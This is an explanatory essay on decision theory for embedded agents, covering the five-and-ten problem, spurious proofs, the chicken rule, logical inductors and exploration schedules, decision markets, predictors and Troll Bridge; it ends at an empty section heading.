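$$P(\text{gets } 10 \mid \text{takes the } 10) = \frac{P(\text{takes the } 10 \text{ and gets } 10)}{P(\text{takes the } 10)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, this is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities gets an answer, but Demski and Garrabrant show that the answer can be wrong.

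### Proving that the better note is worthless

Their agent works as follows:

1. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the agent in fact takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, even though taking it would pay 10. "If I take the 10, I get a million" is true for the same reason.

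That alone doesn't explain why the agent would take the 5 in the first place. The explanation comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem is then

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove such a statement only for claims that it can already prove.

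Now let P be "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. This argument uses only the code of the agent and of the program that pays it, so the agent's own proof system can carry it out.
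4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the 5 because it has proved that taking the 10 would get it nothing, which is true only because it takes the 5. Searching longer makes the problem worse, because the agent is more certain to find the proof. Unlike a player in a self-confirming equilibrium, who holds a false belief that a single trial could expose, this agent has made no logical error and has proved only true statements.

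The program favours the 5 slightly, because it takes the 10 only by default. A fairer agent could look for any proof of what both notes pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better note. In this simple case it takes the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the paying program as a more complicated equivalent, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

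People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this strange idea does no harm because it is about the worse option.

### The chicken rule

One remedy is the chicken rule. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can prove this, it takes that action.

The chicken rule prevents the spurious proof if the proof system proves only true statements and the agent's first search is long enough. Suppose the agent could still prove that taking the 10 pays 0. It can also prove that taking the 10 pays 10, by reading the program that hands out the money. Together, these would give a proof that the agent doesn't take the 10. If the first search found that combined proof, the chicken rule would make the agent take the 10, so the system would have proved something false.

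The agent never actually has to do anything foolish under this rule. It only has to be true that it would.

The chicken rule depends on the agent being able, at least in principle, to prove the payoffs of its actions. One researcher pointed out that an idealized agent with a "halting oracle", which determines whether any given program ever stops, doesn't need the rule. Another replied that the interesting cases are those where the agent lacks the computing power to prove an action's payoff and has to generalize from experience.

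### Probabilities from a market

Such an agent needs probabilities for claims that it could settle by calculation but hasn't had time to. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can be unsure about such things. It simulates a market in which every claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the algorithm's probability for the claim. A slow process proves one theorem after another, and the simulated traders try to profit by predicting what it will prove.

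Suppose that for ever larger *n*, shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" cost 30 cents. About one in ten of these claims is true, so a trader that sold a share each time would collect 30 cents and pay out 10 cents on average. If no fast program can predict the digits, prices must settle near 10 cents to prevent traders from profiting this way.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as any sequence of prices that traders cannot exploit in this way. More precisely, no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time (roughly, without the amount of calculation growing unmanageably) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They prove that their algorithm meets this standard, and that any logical inductor learns many kinds of mathematical pattern long before proofs are available. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities.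 The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't make decisions.

### A bet that never settles

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that uses such a market to choose between the 5 and the 10 in each round. The agent gets its estimates from conditional contracts. If the agent takes the 10, a contract on the 10 pays whatever the agent receives. If it takes the 5, the market cancels that contract and refunds the price. The price is therefore the market's estimate of what the 10 would pay, and the agent takes the note with the higher estimate.

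Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market, which the definition of a logical inductor allows. The trader uses it to hold the estimate for the 5 at its correct value and the estimate for the 10 at zero.

1. Traders that know better buy contracts on the 10, but they don't have enough money to move the price much.
2. The agent sees a higher estimate for the 5 and takes it.
3. The wealthy trader's bets on the 5 were accurate, so they lose nothing.
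4. The market cancels all the contracts on the 10, so the wealthy trader loses nothing on those either.
5. In the next round, the trader still has all its money and does the same again.

The prices still meet the definition of a logical inductor. Traders can normally profit from a mistaken price at the expense of whoever was keeping it wrong. But here the market refunds everyone who bets on the 10, so traders who are right earn nothing.

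Garrabrant shows that some logical inductors behave like this, but not that all do. When asked whether the wealthy trader represents the real difficulty, a commenter answered that logical inductors are too hard to analyse in detail, so researchers study the worst case and expect it to correspond to real problems.

The same exchange considered a less demanding fix, in which extra traders would keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. This would make the conditional estimates well defined, but it wouldn't make the wealthy trader lose money, because that happens only if the agent actually takes the 10.

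Epsilon-exploration makes this happen. Suppose the trader starts with 1,000 and loses 1 each time the agent takes the 10. With epsilon at 0.1, the agent picks the 10 at random about once in twenty rounds, so the trader's money lasts about 20,000 rounds. After that, better-informed traders can set the price, and the agent takes the 10 except when it explores.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, the wealthy trader could bet only in the rounds without exploration and never lose. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of the one it will take. This is the chicken rule with near-certainty in place of proof. Unlike an agent with the original chicken rule, an agent that explores sometimes takes the worse note.

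### Two reasons to explore

The agent in a bandit problem explores to learn something it can use later, so it has no reason to explore in the last round.

The agent in the five-and-ten problem may already know what each note is worth from reading the program that pays it. It explores so that the question "what if I took the 10?" has an answer based on something that really happens. It needs that answer even if it will face the choice only once, when no later round could make up for the loss from exploring. With a constant epsilon, it also keeps incurring that loss forever.

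Some decision theorists consider this second use of exploration a hack. They argue that a good theory of choice shouldn't require an agent to act at random just to evaluate its options. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't know what it will do, because it might yet find a good argument for any of the actions, and the theory should use that uncertainty instead.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why a little natural uncertainty is often not enough to stop an agent from reasoning spuriously about its options. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go through the same spurious reasoning about the case where it does. Second, the agent may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can then calculate what to expect if it goes right, but it will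 expect a disaster, because an agent with damaged circuits would do badly on any path. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right path itself.

One reply is that keeping an agent from becoming dogmatic about its own actions is a separate problem from explaining what "what if I did this?" means. Researchers can use exploration for the first problem while they work on the second. That seems a reasonable research strategy, though the agent still relies on exploration as a stopgap.

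### Exploring in a vanishing share of rounds

If the agent has to explore, it would prefer to explore less and less over time. As in an ordinary bandit problem, the exploration probabilities must fall towards zero but add up to infinity, as they do if the probability in round *n* is 1/*n*. This assumes that no action does lasting damage. A trader that tried to hold down the price of the 10 in every round would lose money repeatedly and eventually run out.

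But the trader can choose to bet only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores in those rounds with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1. The schedule 2 to the power −*t* has the same probabilities and usually leads to no random trial at all, so the trader will probably never lose a bet. A trader with enough money can therefore make the agent take the 5 in nearly all of these rounds forever.

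Rounds whose numbers are powers of 2 become very rare, so mistakes in them barely lower the agent's average payoff if all rounds matter equally. But if those rounds are the important ones, the agent gets nearly all of its important decisions wrong.

Exploring more doesn't solve the problem, because the trader can bet less often. If the agent explores with probability 1/log₂ *n*, for example, the trader can bet in rounds 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. The exploration probabilities in those rounds are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The same strategy works against any exploration schedule that falls to zero and is easy to compute in advance.

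What the agent needs is infinitely many explorations within every set of rounds that a trader could pick out. The traders in a logical inductor are all efficiently computable, so they can pick out only efficiently computable sets, and a computer can list programs that cover all of these. The repair, called density-zero exploration, gives each such set *X* a positive weight *p*(*X*), with the weights adding up to 1. In round *n*, the agent explores with probability

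$$\varepsilon_n = \sum_X p(X)\,X_n$$

where *X*ₙ is 1/*k* if *n* is the *k*th element of *X*, and 0 if *n* is not in *X*.

Suppose there were only two sets, all rounds and the powers of 2 (starting from 2), each with weight 1/2. Round 1,024 is the 1,024th round and the 10th power of 2, so the agent explores with probability ½ × 1/1,024 + ½ × 1/10, or about 5%. Round 1,025 isn't a power of 2, so the agent explores with a probability of only about 0.05%. The agent is therefore about a hundred times as likely to explore in round 1,024, when the trader might strike.

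With all the sets included, the schedule has both of the properties it needs:

- The *k*th time a trader strikes on a set *X*, the agent explores with probability at least *p*(*X*)/*k*. These probabilities still add up to infinity, since *p*(*X*) is a fixed positive number. So a trader can't strike on *X* forever without running out of money.
- The probability of exploring still tends to zero. A finite number of sets carry nearly all of the weight, and the contribution of each of them shrinks towards zero. The remaining sets can never contribute more than their own small weight.

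The guarantee can take a very long time to help. If a set has weight 1/10, the trader has to strike about 12,000 times before the set's own share of exploration adds up to one expected trial. At weight 1/1,000, this rises to about 10^434 strikes. Sets that take a long program to describe have much smaller weights than that.

The obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often also has a gap, which Appel pointed out in *A difficulty with density-zero exploration*. A logical-inductor agent explores when a calculation that the market can't predict comes out a certain way, rather than truly at random, so probabilities that add up to infinity don't by themselves ensure that it explores infinitely often. The natural argument again uses a trader. If the agent explored only finitely often, a trader could keep selling shares in "the agent will explore in this round", collecting 1/*k* for the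 *k*th share, and its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor doesn't allow that, so the agent must explore infinitely often.

The argument can fail if word of whether the agent explored reaches the market late. The trader then has to sell new shares before the old ones are settled, so its possible debts may grow without limit, and the definition covers only traders with limited risk. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may trade too rarely. For example, if the result of round *n* arrives only in round 2*n*, the trader can sell in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and it collects at most 2 in total.

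Appel later added that this isn't really an issue if there is a subsequence of rounds on which feedback arrives soon enough and the exploration probabilities still add up to infinity. The agent then explores infinitely often on that subsequence, and so in the whole sequence.

### Decision markets

Markets with human traders have the same gap. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen under each option and the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. The market cancels all bets on the rejected options. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

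*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. A market currently gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays experts for improving a forecast, so she could earn something by correcting the figure for A. But if she reports honestly, the manager hires B, the market cancels the bets on A, and she gets nothing.

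She does better by lying about B. If she pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A, and she expects a reward for her correction. She isn't penalized for the lie, since nobody will find out how B would have done.

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make experts strictly prefer honest reporting if and only if the decision maker takes every option with positive probability. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly reject. Any given report earns both experts the same expected payment, so no payment rule can make each strictly prefer to tell the truth.

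An expert has no reason to influence a decision if each payment for her forecasts is divided by the probability of the option that the decision maker took. Suppose a manager hires A with probability 0.05. The expert's payment for her forecast about A is then 20 times as large when A gets the job, so her expected payment for that forecast is 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the ordinary amount. It would be the same if the manager hired A with probability 0.95. The expert also has a reason to be honest about B, because the manager might hire B.

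The manager's largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability of the random choice approaches zero. If the ordinary payment could be as high as $100, the manager must be ready to pay $2,000 when the chance of hiring A is 5%, and $10,000 when it is 1%. Chen and colleagues also see a credibility problem, because the manager has to promise to hire the worse developer now and then, and nobody may believe that promise.

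### The 2025 debate

Most proposals for futarchy leave out the random choices. In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this omission makes them unsound. A conditional market estimates what happens in cases where someone chooses an option, which may differ from what choosing it would cause.

In Dynomight's main example, the market decides which of two coins to flip, and the contract on each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands the same way every time, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads, so A is slightly better. But if traders expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes, they will pay more for B. If B always lands heads, the market will flip it and they will win. If it always lands tails, the market will flip A and they will get their money back. The contract on B can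 therefore be worth nearly $1.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market in which the truth about B would come out 24 hours before the close. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* reports that traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. The prices were accurate once traders knew the truth, so the market was misleading only before the moment of decision.

Hanson accepts that prices can be badly biased, but only when traders set the price before new information appears and someone then decides based on that information. He thinks organizers can usually avoid this by letting insiders trade, announcing the decision just before they make it, and treating "wait and decide later" as an option with its own market. He adds that making decisions at random also solves the problem.

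A commenter on Dynomight's post defended the markets in another way. Traders can safely overbid for an option only while they expect the market to reject it. If a trader pushes the price high enough for the option to win, the bet settles on the actual result, so that trader should bid only what the option is worth. If this is right, the winning option may still be the best one, even though the prices of the rejected options mean little. The same commenter saw that the defence might fail against a malicious trader with enough money. Bets on rejected options never settle, so better-informed traders can't win that trader's money. Another commenter pointed out that this is the wealthy trader from the five-and-ten problem.

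In January 2026, Scott Alexander suggested a workaround without random choices in *Mantic Monday*. Suppose voters want to know which party would be better for the economy, but an oil discovery before the election would both help the economy and make one party more likely to win. In his example, one party's policies would add 3 percentage points more to growth, but the ordinary conditional markets show a difference of only 1.4. Alexander would add a second set of markets to predict the first set's prices on the day before the election, when everyone will know about the oil. These show the full 3-point difference. He concedes that information still hidden on that day could distort the result. The second set also settles on the losing party's price, which nobody ever compares with an outcome.

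In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have accepted. This sacrifices less value than making changes at random, and it gives good estimates of what happens without a change. But changes that the market would reject still have no chance of adoption, so Chen and colleagues' condition fails for those changes.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a little randomness won't help much. Suppose someone proposes an enormous bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. It would waste half a billion dollars, but traders expect the market to approve it only when the economy is strong. Welfare is therefore higher when the market approves the bull, and that is what the contracts reward. Deciding 5% of cases by a coin flip weakens this false association by only 5%.

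The organizers could instead settle only the bets on randomly made decisions and cancel the rest. In the essay's example, 1% of decisions are random, and officials otherwise choose the option with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor who props up his own price then wins the contract through the higher price in about 79% of cases and loses his bets in only 0.5%, so he could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the contract. A trader who correctly bets against him collects in only 0.5% of cases and has his money tied up in the rest. Dividing payments by probabilities, as Chen and colleagues do, would multiply both the contractor's losses and the trader's winnings by 200 whenever a bet settled, but someone would have to guarantee those sums.

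## What does exploration teach when a predictor cannot foresee it?

Exploration stops the wealthy trader from holding down the price of the 10 forever, but it can mislead the agent about its considered choices. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant points out that an agent that explores can take the same action either because that action has the highest estimate or because the exploration step fired. The two processes may take different amounts of computing time, and a predictor, like the interviewer of the would-be security guard, may foresee only the considered choice.

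### A reward for being predictable

Garrabrant adds a predictor to the five-and-ten problem. With his amounts scaled up for illustration, the agent receives

$$\text{payoff} = \text{amount taken} + 100 \times P(\text{agent takes the 5})$$

where the probability is the predictor's. An agent that predictably takes the 5 gets 5 + 100 = 105, and one that predictably takes the 10 gets 10 + 0 = 10. As in Newcomb's problem, the large prize depends only on the forecast. But this predictor knows no more than the agent does, because both get their probabilities from the same logical inductor.

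In the talk *What would I do*, Garrabrant explains how an agent can make its trials unpredictable to itself without randomizing. The agent normally takes the 10, but it takes the 5 whenever the market's probability of this is below some threshold, say 1%. If shares in "the agent takes the 5" stayed below 1 cent, the agent would take the 5 every time and each share would pay a dollar. If they stayed above 1 cent, the agent would never take the 5, and anyone selling shares would profit. The price therefore settles at about 1 cent, and the market can't predict which rounds will contain a trial, though an algorithm with more computing time might be able to.

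Suppose the agent starts out favouring the 5 and tries the 10 in one round out of a hundred:

1. The predictor gives the 5 a probability of 0.99 in every round, so the agent usually gets 5 + 99 = 104.
2. When the agent tries the 10, the forecast is still 0.99, so it gets 10 + 99 = 109.
3. The agent knows the forecast, and for the same forecast the 10 pays 5 more. It switches to the 10.
4. The predictor's probability for the 5 falls to 0.01. The agent now gets 11 from the 10, and only 6 when it tries the 5.
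5. The 10 is still ahead by 5, so the agent keeps taking it and earns about 11 a round.

If the predictor can foresee the trials, the agent learns the opposite. Trying the 5 then pays 105 and trying the 10 pays 10, so the agent settles on the 5. (Garrabrant's post has the agent settle on the 10 here, but his own reasoning implies the 5.)

| Agent's usual choice | Can the predictor foresee trials? | Payoff from the 5 | Payoff from the 10 | What the agent learns |
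|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 104 | 109 | Take the 10 |
| 10 | No | 6 | 11 | Take the 10 |
| Either | Yes | 105 | 10 | Take the 5 |

Suppose the agent can't see the forecast and usually takes the 5. With a prize this large, the predictor would need to foresee only a small fraction of the trials of the 10 for the agent to learn to take the 5. If it foresees a fraction *f* of them, those trials pay 10 and the others pay 109, so the average is 109 − 99*f*. This is less than the 104 that the 5 pays once *f* is more than about 5%, so foreseeing one trial in ten would be enough. But if the agent can see the forecast before it chooses, it can compare the two notes at that forecast, and the 10 always looks better by 5.

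Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on who is right about Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would say that the trials measured what they should have, since the 10 pays 5 more whatever the forecast is. But Garrabrant's agent follows evidential decision theory, which favours one box. It behaves like a two-boxer because random trials remove the correlation between its action and the forecast, much as random assignment in a medical trial removes the correlation between a patient's treatment and her prior health.

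### Learning to defect

The same thing can happen in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In Garrabrant's example, the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. Suppose the opponent cooperates with the same probability that it expects the agent to cooperate. An agent that always cooperated would therefore get 3 a round.

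If the agent cooperates in 99% of rounds, so does the opponent. Cooperating then yields 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 on average, while an unforeseen defection yields 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with about 1 per round. Exploration doesn't restore cooperation, because unforeseen cooperation now yields 0.03 on average and defecting yields 1.04. The agent can see that its opponent has stopped cooperating, but judging from its own trials, its choices appear to have had nothing to do with this.

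### Making the trials predictable

An obvious remedy is to explore in a way that others can foresee. Demski considers this in *Predictable Exploration* (2017). For example, the agent could take the 5 in every hundredth round. A predictor would foresee this and pay 105, and the agent would learn what happens when it reliably takes the 5.

One of Demski's two objections is that the agent's own market would also predict the trials, so the problems of unreliable estimates and the wealthy trader would return in every round without a scheduled trial.

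His other objection is that predictable actions do badly in games. If an opponent can foresee that the agent will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can safely defect, so the agent gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting and learns to defect. Predictable trials of single actions also can't show an agent when it should randomize. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses whichever side she picks, although random choices would win half the time.

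A commenter on Demski's post argues that exploration breaks as many of the agent's correlations with its surroundings as possible, and that the agent then treats any that remain as effects of its choice. Breaking correlations helps against an opponent in matching pennies, but it hurts when a partner will cooperate only if she can follow the agent's reasoning. Ideally, the agent would choose which correlations to keep.

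### Exploring over policies

To address the problem with games, Demski proposes exploring policies instead of single actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a policy could base the agent's probability of cooperating on how likely it thinks the other player is to cooperate. His example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player.

Suppose NicerBot adds one percentage point to the probability of cooperation it expects from its opponent. With the payoffs above, an opponent that always defects gets 1.04 on average, while one that cooperates 99% of the time gets 3.02, because NicerBot then always cooperates. So if a sensible opponent can predict when the agent will try NicerBot's policy, it cooperates in those rounds. The agent gets 2.97 from these trials, compared with about 1 from mutual defection, and therefore starts to use the policy in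 other rounds too. When two NicerBots meet, the extra percentage point pushes both towards full cooperation. If each only copied the probability it expected, they could stay at zero forever.

Demski acknowledges that many opponents would defect against NicerBot anyway, including other agents that rely on logical inductors and evaluate their own actions one at a time. A shrewder opponent might also hold out for a better deal, defecting against NicerBot and cooperating only with a version that adds 30 percentage points. The opponent would then cooperate 70% of the time and get 3.6, leaving the agent with 2.1. The agent might learn to accept this, since it would get even less from mutual defection. The commenter replies that NicerBot isn't badly exploitable, since it hardly ever cooperates with an opponent that always defects, and gets 0.99 instead of 1 in that case.

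In another of Garrabrant's examples, exploring single actions fails even though the predictor foresees every trial. The agent knows a bit that the predictor doesn't, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, the agent keeps the note it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0.

An agent that sees a 1 can't change what it would have done after a 0, and one that sees a 0 gets nothing from the forecast. In both cases, taking the 10 earns 5 more than taking the 5, so the agent always takes the 10 and earns 10. The best policy is to take the 5 after a 0 and the 10 after a 1, which earns 5 half the time and 110 the other half, or 57.5 on average. Garrabrant compares this with poker, where a player who bets differently whenever her hand is weak also reveals when it is strong. An agent can discover the better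 policy only by evaluating its responses to both bits together.

### Deciding before knowing too much

Exploring over policies still leaves Demski's other objection, that the agent's own market must not be able to predict the trials. One response is to explore using an early stage of the logical inductor. A market that has run for only a short time can't predict its own trials, but a predictor that runs for longer can.

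This early exploration gives the early stage good estimates, but in later stages the agent can also work out whether a trial is coming. Once it knows that it won't take the 5, it again has no reliable way to estimate what the 5 would pay. One proposed test for theories of choice isolates this difficulty. The agent must forecast the payoff of every action, starting with accurate probabilities about its own behaviour. It then receives an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore, along with other useful information. It can ignore the observation and estimate every action by conditioning, but then it loses the useful information. If it uses the observation, some actions drop to probability zero.

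Demski avoids choosing between these by splitting the decision in two. The agent runs its market for a short time and uses the early probabilities to choose a policy, with some exploration. It then runs the market for much longer, and the policy determines how the agent acts on the result, so the agent can still use what it learns later.

Demski develops the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). Suppose the early stage runs for a thousand steps, the predictor for ten thousand and the agent's full market for a million. By the end, the agent can calculate the forecast for itself, and the 10 looks better by 5. At the early stage, the agent doesn't know the forecast yet, but it does know that the predictor has time to work out which policy it will choose. It therefore chooses to take the 5 whatever the later market shows, and gets 105. If the predictor instead paid the full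 100 whenever it was at least 95% sure of the 5, the agent could do slightly better by choosing, at the early stage, to take the 5 just over 95% of the time.

The method also handles the secret bit, as long as the bit comes from a calculation too long for the early stage. It solves the ordinary five-and-ten problem too, since it still explores. But it leaves several problems:

- **How early is early enough?** If the agent chooses its policy too soon, it relies on wild initial probabilities. If it chooses too late, it already knows the forecast or the bit. Demski has no principled way to pick the moment. A very short early stage also makes learning extremely slow. If it runs for log₂ *n* steps in round *n*, for instance, it has only 20 steps by round 1,048,576.
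- **Some facts arrive immediately.** In one of Demski's examples, a programmer runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers, which is a slight nuisance for the agent but better than not existing. The agent should choose to plant flowers before it infers that it exists. If its first input already reveals this, it is too late.
- **Games remain unsettled.** Demski thinks that two such agents might end up playing something close to NicerBot. But this isn't an equilibrium, because the best reply to NicerBot is to cooperate slightly less than it does.

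Demski calls the method a "dirty hack", but says it solves more problems than any other he knows. He doesn't expect it to help in Troll Bridge, where exploring itself leads to a penalty.

Agents that rely on proofs can't easily copy the method. Such an agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to prove for itself that the predictor is right. Demski thinks it very unlikely that any moment is both. A logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor without such a proof, so he thinks it probably has a suitable moment.

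### Can repeated play settle a one-shot problem?

Garrabrant's agent treats each round as a separate problem, so it never considers how a trial might affect later forecasts. Suppose the predictor instead sets its probability for the 5 to the share of the last hundred rounds in which the agent took the 5. An agent that usually takes the 10 loses 5 when it tries the 5, but the trial raises the forecast by 0.01, and so the payoff by 1, in each of the next hundred rounds. An agent that looks a hundred rounds ahead therefore counts a net gain of 95, rather than the loss of 5 it would count from the current round alone, and can learn to take the 5 even though the predictor never foresees its trials.

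In the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy argues that researchers should study all such problems in this way. An agent has to learn everything it knows, including that a predictor is reliable, so she thinks it makes little sense to assume that knowledge and then ask what the agent should do. She argues that any reinforcement learning algorithm in a repeated Newcomb's problem will learn to take one box, because that makes money. The agent will come to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there, which is physically false but predicts its payoffs correctly.

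The word "any" seems too strong. In the 5-or-10 problem with unforeseen trials, a learner that starts with the 10 and looks only at same-round payoffs gets 11 for taking the 10 and 6 for taking the 5, so it never switches. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove that a learner that chooses by the estimated value of each action can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all best when the predictor expects that policy. Always taking the 5 is not ratifiable, because an agent expected to take the 5 would get 5 more by taking the 10. Kosoy's argument works better when the predictor learns from the agent's past choices and the agent plans far enough ahead to notice this. She accepts that if the predictor only reads the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will learn to take both boxes.

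Demski agrees that a theory of choice needs an account of learning, but he doubts that future rewards are always enough to make the agent leave the 10. If encounters with the predictor are rare and the agent discounts future rewards heavily, it will prefer the extra money now. And if both sides know which encounter is the last, the agent has no later forecast to influence, so it will take the 10. A good predictor foresees this and pays accordingly. Nothing the agent does in the second-to-last encounter can then change the last one, so it takes the 10 there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter.

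Kosoy replies that an agent that cares so little about the future should take the immediate gain. She is mainly interested in agents that discount the future very little, since others don't have time to learn. Demski doesn't think the agent's impatience explains its loss. If the predictor can study the agent's code before they first meet, an agent that predictably took one box would get more money even in the first round.

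Demski suggests that an agent could learn this without repeated encounters by practising in its head. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by imagining games, and an agent can likewise work through smaller versions of a problem before facing the real one. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* similarly argues that an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one of size 10^999 in the same situation, so most of the exploratory trials it learns from can take place in simpler agents. Appel replies that the standard design would explore just as often even if it learned from other agents' trials.

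Kosoy asks how an agent could know that a much weaker predictor would be right the first time, since the agent could calculate the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answers that it could, but has no reason to, and then describes a case where ordinary learning would be enough. The predictor can simulate the agent unless the agent runs a calculation too demanding for the predictor to follow. Over repeated rounds, the agent can learn that it does well if it avoids such calculations and cooperates. In this case, both researchers would have the agent limit its own thinking so that the predictor can follow it.

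Researchers still differ over what to require of an agent that cannot learn how the predictor responds. Kosoy originally thought that an agent couldn't learn to solve problems like the one with the secret bit unless it could commit itself in advance, because nothing it observes shows how the predictor responds to what it would have done in the other case. To address Demski's worry that an agent may make foolish commitments before it knows enough, she suggests that commitments should expire. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of their environment, "basically solves" Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes.

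Kosoy also doubts that every one-shot problem is a fair test. She imagines a "predictor" whose entire program is an instruction to defect, plus a code comment saying that it defects only because it knows the agent will. No agent could make that program cooperate, so failing to do so wouldn't count against an agent's reasoning. Demski accepts that some predictors are too weak to matter, and is willing to stop requiring agents to solve the purely logical versions of these problems if researchers still require the versions that an agent can learn from experience.

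## What happens when a predictor punishes exploration?

The predictors in the five-and-ten problem and the prisoner's dilemma misled the agent because they couldn't foresee its trials. A predictor that recognizes every trial can also mislead the agent, by making the trials go badly. Appel gives an example in *Musings on Exploration*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll under the bridge can tell whether the agent is exploring. The agent gets 0.5 for staying on the near side and 1 for crossing, but if it crosses on an exploration step, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The problem comes from Sam Eisenstat's work on agents that reason by proof, but an agent that only averages its payoffs can have trouble with it too.

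Suppose the agent faces the bridge in every round and doesn't know about the troll. The bridge is restored before each round, so a failed crossing does no lasting damage. The only bandit assumption that fails is that an action's payoff doesn't depend on the agent's reason for taking it. Similarly, someone may welcome a sincere apology but take offence at one made only to see how she reacts.

### Two estimates that confirm themselves

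Suppose the agent explores in 10% of rounds (epsilon = 0.1) and, when exploring, chooses between crossing and staying with equal probability. It therefore makes an exploratory crossing in 5% of rounds. It knows the payoff for staying, and it treats its starting estimate of the payoff for crossing as one past observation.

If it first values crossing at 0.4, it prefers to stay, so it crosses only when it explores. Every crossing pays 0, which lowers the estimate to 0.2, then 0.13, and so on towards zero. The agent's average payoff is

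$$0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.475$$

If it first values crossing at 0.6, it crosses in every round in which it exploits, and the troll leaves those crossings alone. The average payoff is then

$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.925$$

Of its crossings, 90 in 95 succeed, so its estimate tends to about 0.95.

Each agent therefore ends up with evidence for the belief it started with, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. But in that equilibrium, the player never observes the move she is wrong about. The agent that starts at 0.4 crosses about 50 times in 1,000 rounds, fails every time, and becomes increasingly confident that crossing is a bad idea. Its average accurately summarizes those crossings, but the agent is wrong to use it to predict the payoff of a deliberate crossing.

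Exploration lowers both agents' payoffs without correcting either one. Without exploration, the first would get 0.5 a round and the second would get 1. A shrinking epsilon brings their payoffs towards these figures, but the first agent still never learns to cross, even on a schedule that guarantees infinitely many trials. If an agent explores more than two-thirds of the time, failed trials eventually bring its average payoff for crossing below 0.5, even if it started out crossing.

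At an epsilon of 0.1, the agent that starts at 0.6 can also get stuck. If its first crossing is exploratory, its estimate falls to 0.3 and it stays from then on. More generally, it gets stuck if its failures ever outnumber its successes, which happens with probability 0.05/0.90, or about 6%.

A troll that sometimes fails to recognize exploratory crossings is much less effective. If it recognizes nine in ten, the agent that starts at 0.4 has a 1/9 chance of ever having more successes than failures, at which point it will cross by choice. If the troll recognizes fewer than half, the agent is certain to find eventually that crossing looks better than staying.

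### Starting out optimistic

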